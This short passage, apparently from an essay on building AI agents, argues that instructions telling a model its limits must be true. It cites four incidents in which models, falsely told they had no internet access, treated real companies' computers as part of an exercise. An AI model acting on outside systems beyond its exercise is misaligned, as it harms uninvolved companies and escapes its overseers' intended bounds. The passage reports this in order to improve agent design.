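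Telling the model its limits is still useful, because an agent that knows them wastes less time running into them. But the instructions have to be true. In the four incidents, the models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real companies' computers as part of the exercise.
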